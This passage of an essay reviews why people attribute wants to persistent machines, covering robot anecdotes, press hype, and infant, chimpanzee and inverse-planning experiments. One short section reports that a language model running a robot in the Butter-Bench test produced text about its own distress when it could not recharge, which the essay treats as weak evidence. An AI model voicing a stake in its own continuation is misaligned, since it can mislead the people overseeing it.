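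The story of the colonel rests on Tilden's account. Garreau introduces the successful test with "he says" and gives neither the colonel's name nor a date. Other documents make a test at Yuma plausible. Hasslacher and Tilden (1998) listed the Yuma proving grounds among their sources of interest and funding, and Arthur (1996), in *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army*, reported that Tilden was negotiating to clear an army testing range. Arthur also quoted Tilden's reply to people who called his robots ugly, which was that a minesweeper must not look cute because its users would grow fond of it and keep it out of the minefield. Tilden was therefore making the anecdote's point eleven years before the Post printed it. He may have correctly predicted how an officer would react, or he may have changed the story to fit his prediction. In *Mark Tilden on "How will robots shape the future of warfare?"*,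 Tilden (2013) wrote that machines beating on machines have "no emotional connection for us". He meant robots that fight one another, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the colonel's reaction.

Even if every word is accurate, "inhumane" does not mean that the robot wanted anything. The colonel may have thought that the machine was suffering, or he may have found the sight unbearable. The claim about a will came in a retelling. The blog post *Army general shows compassion for robots* (2008) makes the colonel a general in its title, changes the test's location to Los Alamos and calls the robot "amazingly willful". Yet the blogger also calls it non-sentient and says that it has no courage or sense of duty.

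Readers disagreed about the colonel too. On a wargaming forum, one commenter sympathised with him because using such a robot seemed only a small step away from using an animal. In *Robots are a soldiers best friend*, Markconz (2007), who had posted the article, answered that these robots do not suffer unless somebody programs them to. Another member suggested clearing mines with a bowling ball, and the first commenter then wondered whether he would feel as much for a robot shaped like a bowling ball.

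### Gaak leaves the building

On 19 June 2002 a small robot called Gaak got out of the Magna science centre in Rotherham, in northern England. It was one of 12 robots in an exhibition where "predator" robots hunted others that searched for food. Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported that Gaak was in a makeshift paddock outside the arena when Professor Noel Sharkey turned his back on it. When he returned 15 minutes later, it was gone. It had travelled down an access slope and out of the front door, and a visitor nearly ran it over at the entrance to the car park.

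Higgens wrote that Gaak had made a "bid for freedom" and that the robots "think for themselves". The technology site Neowin ran the headline *Robot makes a dash for its life*. Sharkey was more careful. He said he was surprised by Gaak's ability to navigate out of the building and along the concrete floor to the gates, and joked that the robots "won't be taking over just yet".

Nobody in Higgens's report saw Gaak leave the paddock, so the statement that it "forced its way out" is a reconstruction. A later account, the University of Oxford's *Escape of the Gaak*, describes a simpler sequence in which Gaak, a predator, followed a barrier to a gap, went through and kept going. A robot that keeps moving and steers along obstacles will eventually leave any enclosure with a gap in it, even if its program doesn't distinguish inside from outside. The Oxford account also says Gaak crossed the car park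 to the M1 motorway, whereas Higgens's report, published the day after the escape, places it at the car park entrance.

Gaak's single exit, which nobody observed, fits both a robot trying to leave and one that was wandering. Sharkey could have tested for what Lee and McShea call plasticity by putting Gaak back in the paddock several times and moving or blocking the gap. A robot that was trying to leave should have got out by different means, and perhaps faster with practice, whereas a wandering robot would have got out only when it happened on the gap.

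The exhibition's vocabulary also encouraged talk of escape. Before it opened, The Independent told readers to expect robots that passed successful strategies on through "generations" and developed "sophisticated escape routines", apparently meaning ways for prey to evade predators. The centre had built a 500-seat auditorium for the show, and Sharkey was known from the television programme *Robot Wars*. In *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002), one blogger replied "Uh huh" to the statement that scientists were amazed, and added that unexpected behaviour from software is hardly a surprise.

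The same science centre also lost a "flyborg", a 13-foot robotic airship with a computer for avoiding obstacles. A freak gust carried it off while staff were moving it, and they had to warn two airports. A news report reposted as *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway* says that the airship "escaped". People evidently use the verb "escape" without supposing that anything wanted to get out.

### An arm that sweeps up red fluid

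*Can't Help Myself* (2016), by the Chinese artists Sun Yuan and Peng Yu, is an industrial robot arm in a transparent enclosure at the Guggenheim Museum in New York. Dark red fluid spreads across the floor around the arm, which keeps pulling it back with a squeegee. Many people who saw the work online thought the fluid was something like the robot's blood, which it had to gather up to live. In March 2026 the Wikipedia article *Can't Help Myself (Sun Yuan and Peng Yu)* still described the fluid as leaking from the robot's "inner core".

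The museum's technical record contradicts this. *Identity Report* (Zhong and Nichols, 2019) gives the recipe for a five-gallon bucket of the fluid: warm water, 400 millilitres of a plant-based thickener, red and yellow watercolour, and a little black calligraphy ink. Staff pumped about 48 gallons of it onto the floor from a mixing tank in the control room and removed it at the end of the day. The robot got its power through a cable and didn't need the fluid. It wore foam inserts to keep splashes away from its machinery.

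Zhong and Nichols also describe the arm's control program. Four ceiling cameras divided the floor into 32 numbered sectors. Each camera reported the darkest sector in its quarter of the floor if more than 70% of that sector's pixels were dark. The program then followed a few rules to choose the arm's action.

| What the cameras report | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| At least one dark sector, but fewer than four | Moves to the one with the lowest number, often with a gesture on the way, and scrapes it |
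| Four dark sectors at once | Scrapes all four in a row, with no gestures in between |
| No dark sectors | Performs one of three special gestures |

The program chooses a gesture by subtraction. If the arm moves from sector 4 to sector 18, the difference is 14, and gesture 14 is "bow and shake". A difference of 9 produces "scratch an itch", and a difference below 6 produces no gesture. The Guggenheim's educators wrote in *Teaching Sun Yuan & Peng Yu* (2019) that the robot combines its movements at random once it has finished sweeping. Zhong and Nichols are the better authority here because they watched the tests and interviewed the engineers who wrote the code.

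These rules explain much of what the critics saw. Caroline Elbaor, in a review that Zhong and Nichols quote, wrote that the robot grows more frantic the more the fluid oozes. This is a fair description, because the arm drops its gestures and scrapes without a break when all four cameras detect a dark sector. Karen Kedmey thought the robot seemed at times "to pant with exhaustion". But the arm's overall speed was a setting. The artists wanted to run it at 100%, and accepted 70% at the Guggenheim because the floor mount shook.

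The arm does have a goal in the mild sense. It returns the fluid toward the centre wherever it has spread, and never finishes because the fluid always flows out again. A reviewer for Hypercritic, in *Watching Can't Help Myself is like looking at a caged animal* (2020), compared the task to that of Sisyphus. But the artists also gave the arm movements that mimic people and animals, and chose a fluid that looks like blood, so spectators' reactions cannot show how people would respond to persistence alone.

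Sun Yuan placed the will outside the machine. The Guggenheim quotes him as calling the robot his agent, with limitless endurance, and adding, "All you need to provide it with is your will." Some online interpretations weren't about the robot's mind either. The university project page *Logistics and Construction* (2023) records people who read the work as a metaphor for mental illness or surveillance. Somebody who says that the arm is working itself to death may be mistaken about the fluid, or may be using the robot to describe their own job.

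### Headlines about robots that refuse to die

When the Cornell robot that models its own body appeared in 2006, Sohn's *Nonstop Robot* introduced it to young readers by referring to science fiction in which "evil robots refuse to die". Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) used the same phrase for robots made of self-contained modules. The two kinds of robot recover by quite different methods, but the writers described both this way because both keep walking.

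The university promised that its robots would "keep moving no matter what's thrown at them". Another version of the release, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), described a future in which machines are less like fragile tools and more like "resilient, evolving lifeforms". Yu and colleagues themselves made the far more modest claim that their policy usually beats a controller that never encountered damage.

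Accounts of the lost leg were exaggerated in a similar way. According to Tech Briefs, a missing leg can "roll home and rejoin its team". ScienceBlog's *AI-Evolved Robots Survive Amputation and Keep Running* describes the severed leg as "making its own way home" while the rest of the robot limps across the gravel. A detached module can roll, but it could not bolt itself back on if it reached the body. The policy also has no input that indicates where the rest of the robot is, so it cannot steer the module there.

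Some of the engineers' lively language is more accurate. In *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage* (2026), Sam Kriegman, who led the project, told Reuters that chopping the robot in half would leave two robots, whereas any other technology would become two pieces of trash. He exaggerates how fragile other technology is, but each part of the robot can still move. The team also said that a module contains everything it needs "to survive", namely a nervous system, a metabolism and muscle. Electronics360 reports that the team immediately explained that they meant a circuit board, a battery and a motor.

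Other writers credited the robot with a purpose it never had. BBC Science Focus' *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you* compared it to the Terminator. The reward used in training did not involve chasing anyone, and the target speed for the multi-legged bodies was slower than an ordinary walk.

Skild AI's warning that robot videos give a false impression applies equally to headlines. Press offices have good reason to choose dramatic phrases, so their headlines are evidence of what publicists expect readers to respond to, but only weak evidence of what anyone believes about the robot.

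### A language model with a failing battery

In the cases so far, the words about wanting and dying came from people. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test by Andon Labs, they came from the language model controlling the robot, which produced text about its own distress when the robot could not recharge.

It is unclear what those words indicate. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that break down or fear being switched off. A robot that cannot charge is an obvious cue for another such story, so the text is weak evidence of distress. Finding out what produces such text would take many runs that vary the battery level and the instructions separately.

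### Operators who give their tools funerals

Soldiers who use bomb-disposal robots know them for much longer than museum visitors do. Garreau collected several of their stories. One unit's robot, Sgt. Talon, kept working after explosions in front of its camera. The troops awarded it three "purple hearts" for this persistence and promoted it to staff sergeant. Once it broke down during a mission, and an explosion destroyed its replacement. Sergeant Michael Maxson told Garreau that Sgt. Talon seemed to have shut down "because he knew something bad would happen". In this case, the robot's breakdown, rather than its persistence, led a soldier to credit it with foresight.

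Another technician carried the remains of a robot called Scooby-Doo into a repair shop near Baghdad. He said he wanted Scooby-Doo back, not a new robot. Ted Bogosh, who ran the shop, compared the attachment to having a pet dog. He also recalled operators who taped a robot's damaged tracks back on, finished the mission and gave the machine a hero's welcome.

Operators steered most of these robots by remote control. When such a robot went back toward a bomb, it was largely because the operator persisted. The soldiers' loyalty is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to robots that recover by themselves. The soldiers also had reason enough to be grateful because the robots had protected them from explosives.

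Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about their everyday work with robots (Robohub, *Working with EOD Personnel with Julie Carpenter*, 2013). They named their robots but still called them tools. In Harper's, a researcher who had interviewed members of a bomb-disposal team reported that they said they were angry about a disabled robot because it was an important tool, but then they would add "poor little guy" or mention that they had held a funeral for it.

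Carpenter's interviews are better evidence than the colonel's story because she spoke to the people concerned, but she interviewed only 23 people, all in one dangerous occupation. Together with the other researcher's remark, the interviews show that the same person can talk in both ways. Someone who says "Poor little guy" is expressing sympathy and may know exactly what the machine is.

Other people have also described robots in human terms while recognizing that they were machines. Brookings' *Robots at War* (2009) recounts that one serviceman found some comfort in the fact that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother". He said "dies" to make the point that nobody had died. Mark Del Giorno, an engineer who built military robots, told Popular Science for *Robots Go to War* (2005) that you start to associate a personality with each machine, but that the personality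 comes from something like slightly loose steering. He thought he was too close to the code to see the robots as people.

People who know how a robot works can still have this impression. Garreau reports that graduate students in the MIT laboratory that built Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, put up a curtain between themselves and the robot because they could not stand the way it seemed to stare at them.

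### What the anecdotes leave open

These cases show that people react to persistent machines as if something were at stake for the machine. Their reactions range from open talk of will and freedom to pity, military honours and jokes about death. The colonel and the bomb-disposal crews reacted without being prompted by a questionnaire, which is an advantage over many experiments.

These cases don't show how common the reaction is, because writers choose striking events. A newspaper article would not have opened with an officer who let a robot walk on until its last leg was gone, and nobody wrote about the evenings when Gaak stayed in its paddock. Online videos are also selected, and few viewers have seen a damaged robot recover in person. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2021) studied online robot videos. Viewers see the take that somebody chose to upload, usually under a title that already interprets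 it. The comments are reactions to both the take and its title, and they come only from people who felt like commenting.

The cases also combine persistence with other features that could matter more. Tilden's robot persisted, but it was also burned, shaped like an animal and surrounded by explosions. The arm at the Guggenheim had no face or legs, but it had bloodlike fluid and made human gestures. Gaak was undamaged, and people talked of freedom just because it turned up where nobody expected it.

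The hardest thing to tell is whether the speakers mean what they say. Jason Farago, reviewing the Guggenheim show for the New York Times, called the arm "crazed" in the same passage where he explained the rule that set it moving. He clearly didn't need to believe the robot was deranged to find the word apt. Soldiers who hold a funeral for a machine may be grieving, joking or keeping up one another's spirits, and we can't tell which from a report that the funeral took place.

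## Experiments with moving shapes: adults, infants and chimpanzees

The machines that spectators talked about had other noticeable features besides persistence. To isolate the effect of movement, psychologists use films of triangles, discs and boxes. A triangle has no face or limbs, so viewers who say it wants something must be judging by its movement and surroundings. Torabian and Grossman note in *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) that babies and animals can watch such films too.

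### Two triangles and a disc

Earlier researchers had shown people faces without any situation and checked whether they named the right emotion. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel instead showed a film of a situation without faces, and studied what in the film led viewers to their interpretations, whether or not these were correct.

To make their film, Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate, and moved them a little between exposures. The film lasts about two and a half minutes. The shapes move around and inside a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Three groups of undergraduate women watched it twice and then wrote about it.

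Heider and Simmel told the first group of 34 women only to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living things, nearly always people, although two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one scene, the large triangle is inside the rectangle and does not get the door open. All 33 wrote that it was trying to get out.

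The 36 viewers in the second group were told to treat the shapes as people, and answered questions such as why the big triangle broke the house. Thirty-five called the triangle aggressive or something similar, and 34 said it broke the house out of anger and frustration. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. These answers show how closely viewers agree, but they are poor evidence of what people see unprompted, because one of the questions included the claim that the triangle "tried to get out".

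A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more than those of people who watched it forwards. In one story, a man escapes from a cell that stands for Fate.

The 33 women's reports show how readily people describe moving shapes as trying to do things, but not that any of the women believed the cardboard shapes had wishes. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the other, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. The women may have used such words for the same reason.

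Many later researchers used the original film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a new test, with 32 coloured films and 66 viewers, to check whether the result would hold 75 years later. According to Torabian and Grossman, new films of this kind convey plots other than fights in as little as 13 seconds. They also mention an experiment in which viewers sympathised with circles that struggled uphill and rooted for them. The circles had no bodies that could be injured, so slow progress against resistance can apparently win people over by itself.

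### What a baby's gaze can reveal

Adults have seen cartoons and know how stories go. Babies have far less of this experience, but they can't say what they think, so researchers time how long they look. The baby sits on a parent's lap and watches one event again and again until it loses interest, or for a fixed number of showings. Then the researchers change something and show two new events. If the baby looks longer at one of them, the researchers infer that the baby expected that one less.

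Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues used this method to study detours in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then took the rectangle away. In one test event the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight across. The babies looked longer at the familiar jump, as if it no longer made sense. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new.

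Csibra, one of the researchers, reviewed this work and its follow-ups in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). The team also tested younger babies, and Csibra reports the effect at nine and twelve months but not at six. In a control version, the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the jump was unnecessary from the start. Babies who watched that version did not look longer at the jump in the test. Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can identify a goal from the pattern that Heider called equifinality.

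Two of the sequels come closer to what people see when they watch a robot. In the first, a large ball follows a small one, takes a detour when the small ball slips through a narrow gap, and keeps following but never catches up. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour after the gap had widened, or if it rolled past the small ball, which had stopped, so they had worked out a goal that they never saw achieved. Csibra considers this result replicated by Wagner and Carey, whose published study, *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (2005), compared 20 infants who saw a chase with 23 who did not.

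In the second experiment, a ball jumped over a spot hidden by a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it, because the jump alone had led them to expect one. An adult who sees a robot swing its thighs oddly may similarly assume there is a reason for it.

Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, found that babies of six and a half months treated a plain moving box as having a goal. Some psychologists had thought that babies this young credit only humans and human-like things with goals. The box varied its approach slightly from one showing to the next but always took an efficient path. Csibra concluded that variability of behaviour is the most important movement cue for attributing goals.

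### Persistence without a reason

Babies often don't see a goal when something keeps approaching the same object, though this would seem to be the plainest case of pursuing one. In a test devised by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, a hand repeatedly grasps one of two toys, and the toys then change places. Babies look longer when the hand takes the other toy than when it follows the first toy to its new position. But when there was only one object at the start and a second appeared later, several research teams found no such difference in babies aged 3.5 to 12.5 months.

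Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, considered two explanations. Babies might see a goal in the repeated approach but be unable to tell whether the agent will prefer a newly added object, or repetition alone might never have led them to see a goal. To find out which was right, Hernik and Southgate gave some babies a further clue to the goal by showing them an approach that made good sense. A red block went to a single object four times, and then a second object appeared.

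| First four showings (16 nine-month-olds per group) | Looking time when the block went to the new object | Looking time when it went to the old object by a new path | Babies who looked longer at the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block went round a wall in its way | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 |
| The block made the same detours with no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 |
| The block made the same detours round a wall too short to need them | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 |

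Only the difference in the first group was statistically significant. Those babies expected the block to stay with its old object, although they had no information about which of the two it preferred. The babies in the other groups had seen the block approach its object just as often, but its persistence alone did not lead them to expect this.

The experiment also qualifies Csibra's conclusion about the box. The width of the detours varied between showings in all three groups, so variety alone cannot explain the result; the changes also had to fit the wall. A clockwork toy that keeps bumping into a chair leg shows the kind of persistence that these babies did not respond to. A robot that changes its gait after losing a leg is closer to what the first group saw.

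Hernik and Southgate leave open a role for persistence. They cite David and Ann Premack's argument that repeated acts suggest a goal only if they differ at least slightly, whereas the Woodward test usually repeats an identical movement. Their own study had 16 babies in each group, so its result would also benefit from replication with a larger sample.

### What a goal seems to be worth

A robot that drags itself forward on stumps appears to be making a great effort to get somewhere. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) studied whether babies use such effort to judge how much someone values a goal. They showed 80 babies animations of a round character that could approach either a square or a triangle. To reach the square, the character jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it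 jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. It reached the two targets equally often and gave up on them equally often, so the only difference was how much effort it made for each.

In the test, both targets stood at the same distance on flat ground, and the character went to one of them. A second version replaced the barriers with ramps, and a third replaced them with gaps in the floor.

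| What made the approach costly | Babies | Looking time when the character chose the target it had paid less for | Looking time when it chose the target it had paid more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In every version, the babies looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach, as if they had expected it to prefer the other one. The ramps and gaps rule out some narrower explanations. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so the ramps controlled for distance and speed. With the gaps, the character did not have to climb higher for one target than for the other. Liu and colleagues fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance, which makes these results more solid than many in infant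 research. They also fitted a mathematical model of goal inference to the results. *Ten-month-olds infer relative costs of different goal-directed actions* reports that babies of the same age can also compare different kinds of action, such as jumping over an obstacle and going round it.

If adults reason in the same way, a damaged robot should seem to want its destination more the harder it has to work to get there. But the animated character, unlike such a robot, sometimes gave up, and its refusals showed how much it valued each target. A robot with a fixed policy doesn't weigh the destination against the trouble of getting there, because its network keeps issuing commands however much effort they take.

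The character also looked up at each barrier and made an eager "Mmmm!" before it jumped. Liu and colleagues matched these signals across the two targets, so they cannot explain why the babies expected one choice over the other. But the signals gave the babies reason to treat the circle as somebody, regardless of how much effort it made to reach each target. The experiment therefore concerns what babies infer about a character's preferences, and leaves open whether struggling can make an object seem to have preferences at all.

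It is also unclear what "cost" means to a baby. Liu and colleagues say that infants may be thinking of the effort someone feels, or only of physical force. A lorry needs a lot of force to climb a steep hill, but few adults would conclude that it strongly wants to reach the top.

### Simpler explanations

Babies might pass some of these tests without any idea of a goal. In one simpler explanation, described by Liu and Spelke (2017), babies start out expecting things to travel over flat ground while facing whatever they are heading for. A jump across an empty floor would then look strange even to a baby who knew nothing about efficiency. Csibra's control version counts against this, because babies who had seen only needless jumps did not find another one surprising. But they had watched such jumps until they were bored, so the jumps may have stopped seeming strange.

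Other researchers accept that babies see goals but doubt that they see minds. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) uses the example of a chicken crossing the road. We can say that the chicken crossed to get to the other side, or that it crossed because it wanted to be there. The first explanation needs only the action, the outcome and the state of the road, while the second adds a desire. Csibra and Gergely argue that babies begin with the first kind of explanation, which the paper calls teleological, and only later learn to attribute beliefs and desires.

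Csibra and Gergely also suggested a way to test whether people can understand goals without thinking about minds. Children with autism have particular trouble with tasks about what other people think. If understanding goals does not depend on understanding minds, these children should have no special difficulty with goals. Nobody had done the experiment in 1998, but five years later Csibra cited studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes in the same way as typical children. This supports the idea that the two abilities are separate, though it does not show which of them the babies were using. If Csibra and Gergely are right, the infant experiments concern the mildest claim people make about robots, which is that a robot has a goal. An adult who says that the robot wants to reach its goal is also attributing a mental state to it.

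A third explanation is that babies understand the actions they can perform themselves. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes an experiment in which three-month-olds, who can hardly grasp anything, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. After this practice, they expected an adult in the same kind of mitten to keep reaching for the same toy. Babies without the practice did not, and in a related study, watching someone else use the mittens did not help. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes the corresponding theory, that babies of six and nine months see goals only in highly familiar actions such as grasping, and contrasts it with the view that they respond to cues in the action.

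Experience clearly helps babies see goals, but it can't be the full explanation, because they also see them in sliding boxes, which move in ways no baby ever has. In *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions* (2008), babies saw goals even in movements that no human body could make, as long as the movements were efficient.

The method has weaknesses. Many babies cry or lose interest, and researchers exclude them. Hernik and Southgate excluded 19 babies to obtain their first 32, and Wagner and Carey excluded 19 to obtain 43. Results from babies under about five months are mixed, according to Robson and Kuhlmeier. Different measures can also give different results, as Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) found in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* for looking times and predictive gaze, which is where a baby looks before an action ends.

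Some evidence comes from imitation rather than looking times. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. Presumably the others saw why she had needed her head, so they used their own hands.

When 18-month-olds watched someone try and fail to do something, they went on to perform the action the person had been attempting, but 12-month-olds did not. Although 12-month-olds can follow a chase that never ends in a catch, they may not recognise a goal in a string of failures. A damaged robot often fails several times before it walks, so this finding makes it harder to explain reactions to robots by what babies do.

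### Self-propulsion and bad outcomes

In 1990 David Premack proposed that infants treat anything that moves by itself as intentional, which would include nearly every robot. The idea has some support, since babies a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving on their own. Adults also see a single shape on an empty background as alive if it changes speed and direction without being pushed, and more so if it turns to face the way it is going.

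But a thing can look alive without seeming to have a goal. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) review the research on humans and conclude that self-propulsion is not enough to make an object seem like an agent, their word for something with goals and other mental states. Neither children nor adults treat an unfamiliar object as an agent when it wanders about at random. They start to do so when it picks one of two targets, goes round an obstacle, or responds to somebody.

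Babies don't need to see that an object moves by itself to attribute a goal to it. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) removed the signs of self-propulsion, and babies of nine and twelve months still saw a goal if the object's approach was efficient. They argued that babies start from a principle about sensible action rather than a list of cues. Still, twelve-month-olds attribute goals more readily to an object that starts moving on its own than to one launched by another object. In another experiment, babies stopped treating an object as an agent once it had a rod attached that led out of view, where somebody might have been holding the other end. A bomb-disposal robot is also connected to its operator, but by a radio link that bystanders can't see.

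Harm may be another cue. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, tested six-month-olds with a mechanical claw, because babies don't normally see a goal when a claw grasps something. The babies watched a puppet show in which a horse struggled to open a box with a toy inside. Twenty babies saw the claw help lift the lid, and another 20 saw it push the lid shut. All 40 then took the Woodward test with the same claw in place of the hand.

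The babies who had seen the claw shut the box looked for 5.0 seconds when it reached for a new toy and 4.0 seconds when it followed the old one, and 16 of the 20 looked longer at the new toy. After the helpful claw, the times were 3.9 and 4.3 seconds, and only 9 of 20 looked longer at the new toy. The researchers then repeated the show with 20 new babies in each condition, replacing the horse with a third claw so that no character's wishes were frustrated, and the effect disappeared.

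This evidence is only suggestive. Hamlin and Baron began with 16 babies per group, looked at the results, and then added four more to each group, which makes a chance finding more likely to reach statistical significance. Their argument also depends on a difference between the two experiments that was not significant (p = 0.09).

Research on adults supports the same conclusion, however. Hamlin and Baron cite a finding that people attribute more agency to computers that malfunction more often, which fits the soldier who credited Sgt. Talon with foresight when it broke down. A robot that loses a leg differs from the claw because it suffers harm rather than causing it. On this evidence, people might be more likely to see an agent in whatever broke the robot.

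### Chimpanzees that bang on a virtual monkey

Few researchers have asked how other animals decide what counts as an agent. Rapport Munro and colleagues tested six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo that had learned to move through a virtual world by touching a screen. A chimpanzee received fruit if it reached a virtual pig or boar. In the test trials, the chimpanzee lost the prey to one of four competitors: a capuchin monkey, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube or a red pyramid.

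For each chimpanzee, one of the monkeys and one of the shapes moved to the prey by themselves. The other two stood beside the prey, which fell over after five seconds. Each chimpanzee took part in 240 such trials. The researchers recorded whether it reacted emotionally to the competitor, for instance by coughing or spitting at it or banging on its image. Banging was by far the most common reaction. To keep the chimpanzees interested, the researchers included an equal number of trials in which the competitor left the prey alone.

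The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (p = 0.004). They also reacted somewhat more to competitors that moved, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Analysed individually, five of the six chimpanzees showed a significant effect of appearance, and two showed a significant effect of movement. The chimpanzees lost the fruit to all four competitors, so frustration alone does not explain the pattern. Even in trials where the competitor left the prey alone, the chimpanzees reacted to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes only twice. Some went over to bang on the monkey before collecting their prey.

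The paper's title overstates its result. A p-value of 0.06 with six animals hardly shows that self-propulsion has no effect, and Rapport Munro and colleagues call the result a trend that needs further study. They also point out that the monkeys walked while the shapes glided, so the two differed in how they moved as well as how they looked. The monkeys' heads also bobbed slightly even when the monkeys stood still.

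Other explanations are possible. The same six chimpanzees had lost rewards to virtual elephants and gorillas in an earlier experiment, and may have learned that animals on this screen take food. Chimpanzees might also threaten at the sight of a monkey's face, without judging the monkey's goals. Because every moving competitor followed a fixed straight line and never met an obstacle, the experiment provides little evidence about persistence.

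### An old agency detector?

One popular evolutionary explanation is that seeing too many agents is safer than seeing too few. In Hamlin and Baron's example, mistaking a garden hose for a snake does little harm, but the reverse mistake can be fatal. Natural selection would then favour a mechanism that gives frequent false alarms, and pity for a limping robot would be one of them.

Rapport Munro and colleagues think part of such a mechanism may predate the split between humans and chimpanzees. Both species respond to animal features, and neither seems to treat everything that moves by itself as an agent. This makes the proposed detector more selective than the snake story suggests. The chimpanzees reacted little to a cube that rushed up and took the food, though an oversensitive detector might have responded to it. Their false alarms were mostly to pictures of monkeys, including monkeys that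 stood still.

A detector of that sort could help explain why people respond strongly to a four-legged robot with its lower legs cut off, but not why 33 women saw living things in Heider and Simmel's cardboard shapes, which had no animal features. People must have a second way of seeing something as an agent, based on how it deals with its surroundings. The experiments with barriers suggest that babies have this ability before their first birthday.

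Whether chimpanzees share this second route is uncertain. Csibra cites earlier work in which they seemed to attribute goals to actions. But Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which chimpanzees expected a human hand, but not a mechanical claw, to keep reaching for the same object. In other studies, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans anticipated the actions of a human actor but not those of coloured shapes.

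A similarity between two species does not prove that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Humans and chimpanzees both grow up among creatures with faces and limbs, and each could learn separately that such creatures are worth watching. Rapport Munro and colleagues propose tests with bonobos, other apes and more distant animals such as crows and dogs. They also suggest giving chimpanzees a version of the infant experiments, with a featureless box that heads straight for its target when the way is clear and goes around any obstacle.

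## How an observer gets from behaviour to a want

Someone who watches a robot lose a leg and limp on toward a wall sees only movements. To say that the robot wants to reach the wall, the viewer has to infer a cause that can't be observed. The barrier experiments suggest that even babies do something similar when they check whether a detour fits the obstacle. Psychologists have since expressed this reasoning as a calculation, which lets them test whether people's judgements follow it.

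### Planning in reverse

A person who wants coffee and knows where the kitchen is can plan a route there. In inverse planning, an observer starts from the route and asks which destination would have made it a sensible one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

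P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The term on the left, the posterior, is the probability that the agent has a particular goal, given what it did and where it did it. The next term, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The last term, the prior, is the probability of that goal before the agent moved. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies likelihood by prior for every possible goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

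Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of how agents act. In Baker and colleagues' version, an agent on a grid receives a penalty of 1 for every straight step, about 1.4 for a diagonal one and 1 for standing still, until it arrives. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore the shortest path. Real agents make mistakes, so the model makes actions that keep the total low more probable, not certain, and a number called β sets how much more probable. A needless step is strong evidence against a goal if β is high, but the model treats it as noise if β is low.

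Participants watched a dot move across a grid, past a wall, toward one of three marked goals. In some versions, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. They were taking into account the short cut that the dot had not used.

Baker and colleagues compared four models with people's answers in three experiments. In the first, 16 people judged the goal while the dot was still moving. In the second, another 16 saw the path, then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people predicted a new path from earlier ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

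| What the model allows | Goal judged on the way | Goal judged afterwards | New path predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| No planning: the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best fits are very close, but the best-fitting model varies between experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the paths they have seen, and in each experiment the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgements. They tuned β and the other settings to each experiment, with a check against overfitting. The results therefore support inverse planning as a family of models more than any one model.

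Baker and colleagues point out that the third experiment is close to Heider's equifinality. A dot that passes through an empty square once on its way to the goal may have strayed, but if it goes well out of its way to pass through that square from several starting points, people conclude that it means to go there. By the same reasoning, a robot that reaches the wall after several different injuries should seem more purposeful than one that has recovered once.

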